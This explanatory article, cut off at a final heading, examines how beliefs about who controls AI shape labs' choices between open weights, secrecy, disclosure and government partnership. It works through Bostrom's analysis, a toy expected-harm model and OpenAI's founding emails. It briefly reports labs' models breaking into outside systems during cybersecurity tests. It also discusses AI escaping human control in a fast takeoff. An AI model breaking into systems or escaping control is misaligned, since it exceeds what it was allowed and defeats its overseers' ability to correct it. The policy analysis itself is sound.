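# How AI researchers' beliefs about who controls technology shape the safety measures they choose

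## What a theory of control is, and which safety measures it bears on

In July 2026 the heads of several large AI companies published rival plans for AI, which they all saw danger in. Axios, in *AI's manifesto war*, said they disagreed about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

That split is partly about engineering, but much of it is about who people expect to end up in charge. A *theory of control* is a person's belief, stated or implied, about who or what will decide how people build and use powerful AI. An executive who expects a handful of companies to hold all the power has a reason to release models as widely as possible, while one who expects the same models to reach hostile governments and criminals has a reason to restrict access to them.

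People rarely test their beliefs about who controls technology, and many never write them down, so "theory" is a loose word for them. Arie Rip's *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) describes a close precedent. Rip noticed that people in nanotechnology kept returning to genetically modified crops, which had reached an impasse with the public. From that one case, they concluded that nanotechnology would go the same way unless its promoters behaved differently. Rip called this a folk theory because it grew out of the group's own work, served its members' purposes and guided what they did next. Nobody checks such theories systematically, as the blog Soft Machines noted in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*. Theories of control look much the same, and whether they serve their holders' purposes matters because a sincere belief can also be convenient for the believer's employer.

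### Five theories that recur

*Founder control* is the belief that one person or a small group at the top of a lab will decide what the lab does. *Company governance* is the belief that boards, charters, safety frameworks and audits can steer it. (A safety framework is a company's statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.) The two theories lead to different forecasts of what happens when the rules conflict with what the person in charge wants.

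*State control* is the belief that a government will end up controlling the most capable AI, by law, contract or seizure. *Inevitable diffusion* is the belief that AI capabilities will spread to many actors whatever any one lab or state does. *Race without a driver* is the belief that competition sets the pace of AI development, so no lab or country can slow down alone.

Diffusion concerns how many actors end up with the technology, while the race concerns how fast they move. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the individual lab with little say, but either can occur without the other. Two governments could race each other while everyone else fell behind, or a technology could spread worldwide with nobody in much of a hurry.

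People also mix these beliefs, or hold different ones for different periods. A researcher might think that a founder decides today but that a government will decide once the military stakes are clear.

People in this debate use the phrase "state capture" for two nearly opposite things. Some mean a government taking over AI, which is state control. Political scientists usually mean private interests taking over a government. When firms bend a government's rules to their own interest, the clearer name is *regulatory capture*. Both worries appear in a statement that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his main fear was authoritarian governments using superior AI for permanent military advantage or for repression. He was also answering people who accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its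 business, which would be regulatory capture.

### Who will, who should, and whether anyone can

Arguments about control often mix up three questions: a predictive one about who will control AI, a moral one about who should, and a technical one about whether anyone can get the AI itself to do what its operators intend. The answer to the technical question could be no, regardless of who owns the computers.

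Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants governments rather than any one company to hold the tools for slowing AI development and to decide when to use them, according to Axios. That is a view about who should decide, and it doesn't tell us whether he expects governments to do so.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, puts the technical question first. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) read MIRI's essay *The Problem* as allowing that a lab or a government could briefly gain great power from superintelligence, after which the systems themselves would hold the power. For anyone who accepts this, it matters much less whether a founder or a president gets superintelligence first, since neither would stay in charge.

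Researchers' own worries divide along the same line. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their single biggest worry. Of the 3,718 written answers they categorized, about 4.0% concerned keeping AI in line with human values and control, and 3.9% concerned a few dominant actors controlling AI. These two worries are easy to confuse because the word "control" applies to both.

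People can fear an outcome without expecting it. Someone may think a government takeover of AI is unlikely and still spend a career trying to prevent it because the stakes are so high. A person's choice of safety measure is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of what they expect to happen.

### The measures

*Openness* means making research, code or trained models public, and a person can support any one of these without the other two. The most disputed form is *open weights*, which means publishing a trained model's parameters (the numbers set by training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 published its weights in July 2026, when it was nearly as capable as the best models then available.

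*Secrecy* means withholding methods, models or the existence of capabilities from the public and from rivals. It comes in degrees. In the summer of 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's next model family, Astra, made progress on ten open mathematical problems. OpenAI announced the results but withheld the model. Amodei's statement describes a hypothetical case much closer to total secrecy, in which China trains a model in secret and gives it only to its army and its security ministry.

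*Disclosure* means telling regulators, auditors or the public about a model and its risks without releasing the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this that summer when they reported that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Government partnership* covers testing agreements, contracts, shared oversight and joint projects between labs and a state. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for example, proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the US federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, and testing would be voluntary at first.

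A person could oppose every release of model weights and still want developers to publish their test results. The usual objection to open weights is that nobody can withdraw them after release, and that it is very hard to monitor their use or keep safeguards in place. Telling a regulator how a model performed on a test for help with biological weapons has none of these drawbacks, provided the report doesn't include instructions for making them. Many people treat openness and disclosure as degrees of the same thing, and so wrongly assume that anyone against open weights must want to keep the public uninformed.

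Amodei comes fairly close to this combination, though he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and rejects a ban on open weights. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones, and he wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model of either kind. A summary from Fudan University quotes him as saying that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI, by contrast, signed an open letter supporting open weights while it continued to sell closed models, so the measure a lab endorses for the industry may differ from what it does with its own best work.

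### Determinism, imaginaries and the certainty trough

Sociologists and historians studied such beliefs long before the current AI companies existed. One of their oldest subjects is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill produces one with industrial capitalists. Historians of technology have tended to reply that people make technologies for their own reasons and that democratic politics can redirect technology.

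One version of determinism survives this reply reasonably well. If armies and firms that adopt a useful technology beat those that refuse it, the refusers give in or disappear, and the technology arrives even if most people would have preferred to do without it. This reasoning, which is behind the race without a driver, doesn't require machines to have a will of their own. It is more convincing when applied to many countries over decades than to one company over a year, because a founder or board can plainly decide whether to release a model. A person can therefore be a determinist about the long run and still believe that founders control individual releases.

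In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to say that developers should build AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the alignment of AI with human values as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). These are differences between groups, so the same people did not necessarily hold both views. Still, belief in inevitability was associated with both, so one should be cautious about inferring researchers' policy views from their forecasts.

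A second idea, *sociotechnical imaginaries*, comes from Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who defined them in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", based on shared ideas of the social order that science and technology could bring about. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future* that the first version of the concept, from 2009, concerned nations and their scientific projects. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, an imaginary is less explicit and less tied to a particular issue than a policy agenda. Governments use imagined futures to justify new investment, and the resulting advances make them look like good stewards.

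Oldenburg and Papyshev applied the concept to three camps in the AI debate, with one text for each. They used MIRI's essay to represent those who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for those who want to accelerate AI development, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of present-day harms. They argue that all three texts present the future as fixed unless the reader accepts the proposed remedy, whether that is a global off-switch, free markets or grassroots resistance.

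The comparison is useful, but "determinism" seems too strong a word for what they found. The claim that AI will entrench inequality unless communities organise against it is a conditional forecast, which leaves people something to do. The concept of imaginaries also fits awkwardly, because Jasanoff uses it for *desirable* futures that institutions have already taken up, and nobody desires human extinction. Unlike an imaginary, a theory of control can be held by one person alone and can describe an outcome that person dreads.

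The third idea concerns how much confidence such beliefs deserve. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argued that the people closest to a technology are not necessarily the ones who trust it most. In earlier work on nuclear missile guidance, he had found that those who produced the knowledge about accuracy were the most aware of its weak points. People one step removed, who relied on the technology without building it, were more certain. Uncertainty rose again among outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident middle group forms the trough.

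*Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) reports something similar from 24 interviews about animal disease, many of which touched on the models that guided Britain's response to foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. One person who used the models admitted spending little time on how uncertain their inputs were, and assumed that some scientist had checked. The modellers knew about the uncertainty but had a reason to keep quiet. "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start", one of them said, since policymakers might then ignore good advice. The paper also compares two documents that shared an author. The first, a scientific paper, said its model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would catch the disease, while the second, a government report completed a year later, called farm-level results of limited use. Experts can evidently express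 confidence in public while holding doubts in private, so an open letter or testimony about AI may not show everything its author believes.

Makers are also not always the best judges of their own work. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting the flaws in their own models. She also found it hard to distinguish makers from users, because several groups contributed to each model.

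O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports MacKenzie's pattern for AI, but this goes somewhat beyond their data. They found a wide spread of opinion, with no single worry accounting for more than 11% of answers, but people who disagree with each other may each be sure of their own view. They also compared researchers with the British public, not with the executives and investors whom the pattern would place in the trough. The pattern is also hard to apply to theories of control, because an engineer who works closely with a model may be far from the boardroom or the White House, and so have no special knowledge of who will give the orders.

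Commentators often pair each theory of control with a safety measure, as in the last column of the table. These pairings are a hypothesis, which would be wrong if people who share a theory regularly backed opposite measures, or if colleagues at one lab backed the same measure whatever they believed about control.

| Theory of control | Who or what decides | What its holders tend to fear | Measure that people usually link to it (hypothesis) |
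|---|---|---|---|
| Founder control | One person or a small group at the top of a lab | Lasting personal power with no check on it | Openness, so that no small group holds the technology alone |
| Company governance | Boards, charters, safety frameworks and audits | Rules that give way under commercial pressure | Disclosure to auditors, regulators and the public |
| State control | A government, by law, contract or seizure | Repression, military misuse, or a hostile state in the lead | Government partnership, with secrecy towards rival states |
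| Inevitable diffusion | Many actors, none of whom can stop the spread | Misuse that nobody can recall, or a few gatekeepers who leave everyone else defenceless | Open weights, with wide access for defenders |
| Race without a driver | Competition between labs and between countries | A pace faster than anyone can make safe | Government partnership across borders, to build a shared brake |

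## How a belief about control becomes a reason to release, withhold or share with government

The pairings in the table above depend on further judgements, because believing that a founder will control AI is not in itself a reason to want models open or closed. Someone also has to judge who will hold the capability if nobody intervenes, what that holder would do with it, and what other people would do if they had it too. They also have to judge whether the proposed measure would change any of this. Withholding a model, for example, achieves little if a rival is about to publish an equally good one.

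OpenAI's founders publicly reasoned this way when they launched the organisation in December 2015. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI in everyone's hands, not just those of a company like Google. In their view, if one system was far more powerful than any other, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a malicious person gained control of it. Altman thought that most people are good, so many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. OpenAI would therefore make its work available to all.

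In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander quoted the interview and disagreed about what other people would do. He worried less about Dr. Evil than about "Dr. Amoral", a developer who wants to finish first and doesn't care whether a badly designed AI might escape human control. A careful rival, Dr. Good, might discover how to build a very powerful AI and spend years testing it before turning it on. But if Dr. Good had published the designs, Dr. Amoral could download them and skip the testing, so openness would let the most careless person in the world decide how soon the AI is turned on.

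Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, since the main danger would then be a single owner with too much power. But if progress was slow, he expected governments to break up any company that grew too strong. He and OpenAI's founders could therefore have agreed completely about who would control AI if OpenAI didn't exist, and still have disagreed about openness.

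### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, knew of no academic work on openness in AI development when he took up the subject. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. When Bostrom wrote of "openness" without specifying a kind, he meant releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

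He thought nearly any increase in openness would do some good in the short term, because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. The medium-term effects were less clear. A rule forcing every developer to be open could reduce the profits from new ideas, and therefore the money for research, but it would also save labs from duplicating each other's work. A single lab choosing to be open would probably speed up progress. He expected faster progress to be good on balance for some time, mostly through economic growth.

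He considered two long-term problems. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the *political problem* is how to get the people who have such systems to use them for the common good. Openness affects both by making the race between labs closer. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

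Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is ready. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can do this work and stay in front, but a developer one month ahead would lose its lead. A developer with a small lead could also lose it by adopting any safety measure that makes its AI slower or less capable. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom regarded this loss of the option to pause as an important drawback of openness in the late stages of AI development.

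He agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Who gains instead depends on what is scarce. If it is computing power, open algorithms favour governments and others who are already rich and powerful. If it is the last missing idea, openness helps small groups. Under complete secrecy, a team has to find every idea itself. If five ideas are necessary and a large team is twice as likely as a lone researcher to find each one, it is 32 times as likely to find them all. When the first four are public, it is only twice as likely to complete the set. Openness could therefore raise the chance that a handful of people gain control of the future, which is roughly what its supporters hoped to prevent.

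Bostrom also distinguished capture by a small group from a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could represent everyone. He feared that a world without a singleton would be helpless if some future technology, such as an engineered microorganism that anyone could release and nobody could stop, made attack much easier than defence. Openness makes a singleton less likely. Although he was attracted by the protection that openness gives against capture by a small group, he judged its political effects to be negative for human survival on balance.

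He was also sceptical of the founders' hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. Labs that share code may build AIs with the same flaw. He pointed out that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

His discussion of nationalisation shows that the effect of openness depends on what a lab publishes. Publishing what its systems can do helps a government see when to take over. Publishing the science and code makes a takeover harder, because the knowledge is already spread across many labs and countries. Someone who expects and dreads state control therefore has a reason to publish code and say little about capabilities, while someone who welcomes it has a reason to do the reverse.

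Researchers disagree about whether knowing more about rivals' progress makes a technology race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. They found that the danger can rise with more teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge of each other's progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that such knowledge can raise or lower the danger, since states that discover they are far apart may compete less.

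In an illustrative version of the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common limit on the share of effort spent on research would stretch that to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace without a limit, because none could get ahead and each would still bear the danger its own research added.

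This seems to contradict Bostrom because the two analyses assume different prizes. Bostrom's tight race still has a winner, while Gan's ideal openness leaves nothing to win. Bostrom himself noted that developers who expect to share fully in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. No frontier lab today is nearly as open as Gan's result requires, so it gives little support to the case for partial openness.

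### The search for a compromise

If a dangerous form of AI is far off, whatever a lab publishes now will have spread anyway by the time the race to build it becomes close. Bostrom therefore considered starting open and closing later, a switch that OpenAI's founders also discussed in private emails. This would keep the early benefits of openness and avoid the worst of its later drawbacks. But a lab that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

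In *Clopen AI*, the computer scientist Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued that total secrecy and total openness both looked really bad, and preferred to decide by the kind of information. She wanted labs to share papers and data, which are hard to turn into a working system, and to hold back the complete code for an AGI. They could also publish the code that defines the AI's goal, without the code that achieves it, so that the public could check the goal. This last idea works less well for current language models, which pick up much of their behaviour from training data and feedback, so a published objective would reveal only some of it. She admitted that it would be hard to verify what any company was really sharing.

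Others thought even sharing research did harm. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post from the early debate, argued that OpenAI's published results would help unknown groups catch up with DeepMind, which had at least put some resources into safety.

Alexander has since softened his position. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he called himself neutral on open weights, though he doubted that they could last. He explained that critics of OpenAI's original plan had not yet understood how much computing power would matter. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, which would let anyone with a model become a frontier lab. People who download an open model today can use it but can't easily improve on it. He also put the best closed models about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers some time to warn of dangers and prepare. He changed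 his mind because he revised his view of what other people could do with a release, which didn't require him to trust the labs more.

### A small model of the choice

The following model compares the expected harm from withholding a capability with the expected harm from releasing it. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let q be the chance that others get the capability even if its developer withholds it. Let M be the harm from wide access, C the harm from a single holder, and B the benefit of releasing early. B can be negative if a delay would give defenders time to prepare.

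Withholding costs qM + (1 − q)C

Release costs M − B

Release is the better choice when M − B is less than qM + (1 − q)C, which simplifies to:

(1 − q)(M − C) < B

The left side is the extra harm that release causes. This harm arises only when withholding would have worked, so M − C is multiplied by 1 − q.

If M = 10, C = 4 and B = 1, wide access is much worse than a single holder, and early release helps a little. Release is then the better choice only if q exceeds about 0.83. If C is 12 instead, because the holder can't be trusted, release is better at every value of q. If C is 4 but B is −2, because defenders need the time that withholding gives them, withholding is better even at q = 1, when everyone is certain to get the capability eventually.

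| Situation (M = 10 throughout) | q | C | B | Cost of withholding | Cost of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted holder, spread fairly likely | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 7.6 | 9 | Withhold |
| Trusted holder, spread very likely | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 9.4 | 9 | Release |
| Distrusted holder | 0.6 | 12 | 1 | 10.8 | 9 | Release |
| Spread certain, delay helps defenders | 1 | 4 | −2 | 10 | 12 | Withhold |

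A third option is to partner with a government. Suppose the state's security services make theft and leaks less likely, which lowers q to q′, but the state ends up in control, with harm S. The expected harm is then q′M + (1 − q′)S. With q = 0.6, q′ = 0.2 and C = 4, partnership has an expected harm of 6.8 if S = 6 and 8.4 if S = 8, compared with 7.6 for withholding. The two are equal at S = 7. Someone who thinks control by the state would be somewhat more harmful than control by the lab can therefore still prefer partnership, because others are less likely to get the capability. For someone who distrusts both equally, with C and S at 12, release has the lowest expected harm, at 9.

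Whether a partnership lowers q is uncertain. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, considered an extreme form, a merger of all Western efforts to build AGI. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Forethought tentatively judged the merger harmful overall because it would concentrate power, which amounts to giving S a high value. A testing agreement barely changes who is in charge, but it probably does less to prevent theft.

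The same theory of control can thus support opposite measures. Two people who both expect a founder to control AI will disagree about release if one puts C at 4 and the other at 12. Two people who are both certain that AI will spread can disagree about release only if they disagree about whether delay helps defenders, because at q = 1 the calculation no longer includes the single holder.

How much publication helps defenders varies a lot between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that AI researchers were borrowing their arguments for publication from computer security. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, so publicizing a flaw tends to help defenders, at least once the company has had some warning. They contrasted this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way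 to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. They suspected that openness would bring weaker security benefits in AI than in software.

A different weakness of C is that labs often estimate it for themselves. Bostrom noticed this in a footnote about whether outsiders would dilute the good intentions of an unusually altruistic project. He wrote that most groups will think themselves unusually altruistic whether or not they are, so the argument could easily serve as a rationalisation. A lab that gives itself a low C will usually conclude from the formula that it should keep its models.

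### What the model leaves out

The model treats q as fixed, but q depends partly on what other labs decide. Suppose two labs each put q at 0.9 because they expect the other to publish. With M = 10, C = 4 and B = 1, both release, at a loss of 9. Had they agreed to withhold, q might have been 0.3 and the loss 5.8. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for a norm or a law, but it's harder to ask of one lab whose rivals have already decided.

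The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open model's added risk as minimal if the model only lets people do what they can already do cheaply elsewhere, which is the argument from a high q. But each release in a series makes the next one look less consequential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large total even when each one appears acceptable.

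A developer can also release some parts of its work and withhold others. Ideas, detailed results, code, trained models and easy-to-use tools each help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe expected a publication to mainly benefit people skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. An amateur can do little with a paper that comes without code, and a skilled state laboratory may not need the paper at all.

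Withholding a model can delay attackers and defenders by different amounts, and this timing matters as much as the final outcome. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, replaced the single q with separate speeds at which each group finds a substitute for the withheld model. If well-funded attackers can steal or copy one faster than small hospitals and volunteer programmers can get one, withholding gives the attackers a period when only they have it. Release could still be worse, because a public model also reaches casual criminals who would never have found a substitute.

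Commey also examined a compromise in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. Suppose defenders need two years on average to put protections in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds only about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better. Commey compared this policy with hosted access, open weights with safeguards, and open weights without them under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each of the four was best in some cases. Permanent restriction to hosted access was best in 7.7% of cases when the assumed ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide, so the shares mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

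Few good measurements exist to narrow this down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey pointed out that a gap between release dates is different from the time a particular attacker or defender needs to obtain a model and make it work.

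M, C and S may not belong on one scale. A society can recover from the damage of a wave of computer crime, while a permanent dictatorship or human extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake. The comparison also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom thought that anyone who gives priority to people now alive has more reason to want fast, open development, because some of them could live to enjoy its benefits, while anyone who gives equal weight to future generations should care most about avoiding extinction. Forethought had the same difficulty when it assessed partnership, and could not say whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to build AGI before China but also more likely to become a dictatorship.

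## Control by a founder or a small group: the OpenAI emails and the case against secret development

OpenAI's early history is the best-documented case of people using their beliefs about who would control AGI to decide how a lab should behave. Many of the founders' private emails became public after Elon Musk sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. The founders wrote the emails while still deciding what to do, so the emails are better evidence of their beliefs than what they said in court years later.

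### A lab to rival Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned start-up pay. He also promised to support all regulation, according to the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

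Altman believed that AI was inevitable and that Google would probably develop it first. He didn't say in this email what was wrong with Google, but in June he told Musk that the mission would be to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. He therefore feared a future in which one company held the technology, and he proposed a competing lab as a safeguard.

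Even if AI is inevitable, a second lab might not help. To think it would, Altman also had to believe that his lab would behave better than Google and that a serious competitor wouldn't make both of them hurry. Someone equally sure that AI was coming could have joined Google and tried to improve it.

The governance Altman proposed was much less distributed than the future he described. His June email suggested a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the technology founders Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and Altman himself. The foundation would use the technology for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it, so their plan for preventing control by one small group was to give control to another, though one with a charitable purpose.

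The founders also did not plan to publish everything. In June Altman expected to keep discussing what to open-source. In November, three weeks before the launch, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published that email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. By the time the founders argued publicly for putting AI in everyone's hands, they had already discussed this exception among themselves.

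### The argument for closing later

Demis Hassabis objected almost at once. In an email on 2 January 2016, he told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Earlier public copies of the email hid the sender's name, but the trial document in Internal Tech Emails (2026) shows it.

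Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered within hours. He thought Alexander was worried about a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

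Sutskever argued for secrecy because of how fast AI might improve and who else might build it, not because of whether a founder or a board would run OpenAI. He feared that a reckless outsider would build an unsafe AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Altman had set out to prevent, a single all-powerful company.

A person can hold both fears, but acting on both requires trusting the lab that withholds its work. In the previous section's small model, where C is the harm from a single holder, the founders gave Google a high C and themselves a low one. Neither Sutskever nor Musk discussed in this exchange why OpenAI would be a safer sole owner than DeepMind, so Bostrom's warning that most groups think themselves unusually altruistic applies here.

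Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". So OpenAI's early openness was at least partly a way to hire people. Hassabis had an interest too, since the two labs were competing for the same researchers. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's whole team. Hassabis's interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and Alexander, who had no lab to protect, had already made it.

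The founders didn't keep this plan entirely to themselves. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, and Musk approved it. The answer said that giving away research was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

Meanwhile their fear of DeepMind grew. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* noted that fear of Hassabis runs through the trial documents. The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders were afraid of him, but much weaker evidence that their fear was justified. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, told The Decoder (2024) that most of the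 emails' claims about DeepMind were "absolute rubbish", and that its staff were just scientists trying to do good.

### Brockman and Sutskever turn the argument on Musk

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, far more than they expected to raise in donations. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and a "government project" at some unknown date. Fear of China was already leading him towards partnership with another government, though he gave no details.

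The founders then negotiated over who would control the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and majority shareholder, and Brockman understood him to want between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. In mid-September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman held three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people. With 16 directors, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the lowest share he was comfortable with.

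On paper, Musk was asking for temporary control. But he also wanted every new director to be approved by all but one of the existing directors. Taken literally, this rule would let any two directors reject any candidate, so the board could outgrow Musk's majority only if his appointees allowed it. The rule can be read as a way to keep bad directors out or as a way for Musk to stay in charge indefinitely, depending on whether the reader trusts him.

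Brockman and Sutskever didn't trust Musk enough. In late August they had discussed their terms with Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. According to her notes, they would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years, but insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they had seen during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. As an example, they said he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

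Musk had apparently reassured them that they could always leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so a threat to resign would no longer restrain him. They also thought he might keep control despite honestly intending to give it up. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create one. It was therefore a bad idea, they argued, to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

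They believed that whoever held formal control when AGI arrived would probably keep it. They feared dictatorship by Musk as much as by Hassabis, and they wanted a different company structure to prevent it. They didn't suggest publishing more research so that Musk couldn't monopolise it. In the two best-recorded decisions at OpenAI, fear of founder control led to a rival lab in 2015 and to limits on one person's power in 2017, although commentators often link that fear to openness.

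The letter also suggests that beliefs were not the whole explanation. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pressed Musk on control earlier. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking whether AGI was truly his main one and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

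Musk answered nine minutes later. He wrote that they could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

### Musk leaves

By January 2018 Musk had concluded that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He saw two possible ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and one of AI work at Tesla, perhaps both at once. In an email the following month, quoted in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), he called Tesla the only path that could even hope to compete with Google. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI and to keep it a nonprofit if possible. He told Musk that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI shouldn't be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

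Musk resigned as co-chair in February. That December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind unless it changed dramatically, and that humanity's future was, unfortunately, in the hands of Hassabis.

Years later, Brockman testified that Musk had told him the AI work at Tesla "had to be done in secret" because shareholders wouldn't like it. He also recalled Musk telling OpenAI's staff at a meeting that catching up mattered most and that he wouldn't work on safety. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he had objected at that meeting. He thought Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because someone else might misuse it, and he considered such a race reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom.

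Musk's emails confirm that he favoured Tesla. The only evidence for the secrecy and the neglect of safety is testimony from people on the other side of the lawsuit, including Achiam, who told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. If they remembered correctly, fear of a single controller led Musk from supporting an open nonprofit to wanting a secret corporate project in a little over two years.

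### The 2026 trial

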